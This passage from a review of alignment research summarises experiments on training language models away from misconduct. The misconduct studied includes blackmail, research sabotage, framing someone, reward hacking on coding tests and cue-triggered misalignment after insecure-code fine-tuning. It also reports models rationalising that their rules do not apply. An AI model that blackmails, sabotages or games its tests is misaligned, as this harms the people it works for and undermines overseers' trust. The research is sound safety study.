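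The researchers tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4, mostly with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table shows the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of data | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Demonstrations of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
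| Demonstrations that also explain the reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More demonstrations with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every demonstration showed the model resisting a temptation very like those in the test, but the demonstrations alone had little effect. Explaining the reasons for resisting worked much better. The advice data contained only conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, so it looked much less like the test, where the model itself had to act. It still did as well as the largest set of demonstrations, with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct.

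The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%. The two datasets differed in how heavily they were edited as well as in format, which makes it harder to conclude that advice generally works better than demonstrations.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested more varied safety training directly. They added tool definitions and more complex system prompts to chat prompts already used in reinforcement learning, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The tools were of no use for these requests, yet the model's conduct in the blackmail and sabotage scenarios improved faster during training. The researchers call the effect small but significant. Perhaps the model stopped treating the presence of tools as a sign that its usual standards did not apply.

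Giving a model reasons for its rules may stop helping once training rewards bad conduct. Khursheed and colleagues taught gpt-oss-20b one of three versions of a short constitution. The first gave no reason for its rules, the second said that the model had to follow them because they were its rules, and the third derived them from American interests. They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests phrased in a particular style. The version of the constitution made little difference to the results, and all the models learned to give harmful answers. In 92% of those answers, the models with a constitution first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training.

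This is weaker evidence against teaching reasons than it may appear, because the researchers trained each version only once and loyalty to one country is an odd reason for being honest. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. The benefit of their documents about Claude's constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness.

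A model's stated beliefs can also be a poor guide to how it later behaves. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

### Rewarding good conduct in one domain

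If bad conduct can spread from coding to other settings, perhaps good conduct can too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this in a 2026 OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote synthetic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, each with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. The researchers compared that model with one trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computation.

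The model trained on the new data did better on 44 of 53 other tests of conduct and benefit to users, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The model also became less deceptive when using tools, although the researchers had not specifically trained it to behave well with them.

A stricter experiment used only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. It still cheated often on impossible coding problems, but its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 without any extra coding examples in the training.

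Rewarding the traits led to significant improvement on seven of ten representative tests. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten, so the conversations alone did not produce the gains. This makes the study unusually strong evidence that the content of a reward can affect behaviour in other domains.

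More frequent refusals explain part of the improvement. The trained model refused 23.9% of the time in tests of conduct, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of the time in everyday chat, up from 1.5%. But the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. The average gain on 16 tests based on real user traffic was 3.6 points, much less than the overall average, so ordinary users might notice a smaller change.

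### A broad character or familiar settings?

These experiments have two possible interpretations. Reward training may select a broad character that shows in everything the model does, or it may teach the model to behave in particular ways in settings it can recognise.

The health experiment is the best evidence for a broad character, because health conversations and rigged coding tests have so little in common on the surface. Claude's advice data also supports this, since chat about other people's dilemmas changed how the model acted with tools. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured a model's tendency to exploit a flawed reward, using only coding tasks. Across copies of the model saved during training, this measure accounted for 77% of the variation in misconduct on unrelated questions. Both rose during training, which would produce some correlation anyway,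 but the coding measure started to rise about 45 steps earlier.

The view that trained behaviour is tied to its setting explains why chat training repaired MacDiarmid and colleagues' model in chat but not in agentic work. It also fits an experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, who mixed coding tasks that rewarded cheating with constitution questions in single-turn chat. The questions made up about a quarter of the training, and some were about not gaming a metric, but the model cheated on code just as much as it did without them. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on well-behaved examples caused misconduct mainly in the domain the examples covered. One small Llama model had a misconduct rate of 31.2% on privacy questions after privacy training, compared with 13% after safety training.

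A model's misconduct can spread beyond the task it was trained on and still depend on the setting. Dubiński and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o trained to write insecure code without warning the user. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions and 65% of questions worded to resemble coding tasks. The misconduct that such cues brought out went beyond coding and included harmful advice, extreme views and deception.

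Later training can remove misconduct that appears in every setting but leave misconduct that appears only in response to a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary chat data and insecure code, with the code making up 20% of the examples. They found almost no misconduct on standard questions, but a rate of 22.3% when they asked for answers in the form of Python code. These results come from SFT, but MacDiarmid and colleagues' partial repair suggests that RLHF can have a similar effect.

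OpenAI's data suggests that models have a general character, but that it explains only part of their conduct. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different tests of conduct had an average correlation of only about 0.1. The strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, which is more than chance would produce.

The mixture model helps explain which conduct training selects. Suppose one policy is honest everywhere and another is honest only in chat. If all the safety training is chat, both earn full reward, and which one training produces depends on where the model started. If 10% of the prompts involve tools and the policy that is honest only in chat earns nothing on those, its average reward is 0.9, compared with 1.0 for the policy that is honest everywhere, so training favours the latter. This is a reason to vary the training settings, though Claude's advice data shows that conduct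 can carry over to tool use without any tools in training.

Varying the training prompts doesn't help when their rewards conflict. Suppose a quarter of the prompts are chat questions that fully reward honesty, and the rest are coding tasks that an honest policy passes 60% of the time and a cheating one always passes. A policy that is honest everywhere averages 0.70. One that is honest in chat but cheats on code averages 1.00, so training selects the inconsistent behaviour the developer wanted to avoid. Raising the share of chat questions to 90% narrows the gap to 0.96 against 1.00, but the cheating policy still wins. For the honest policy to score higher, the developer has to stop the coding tasks from rewarding cheating.
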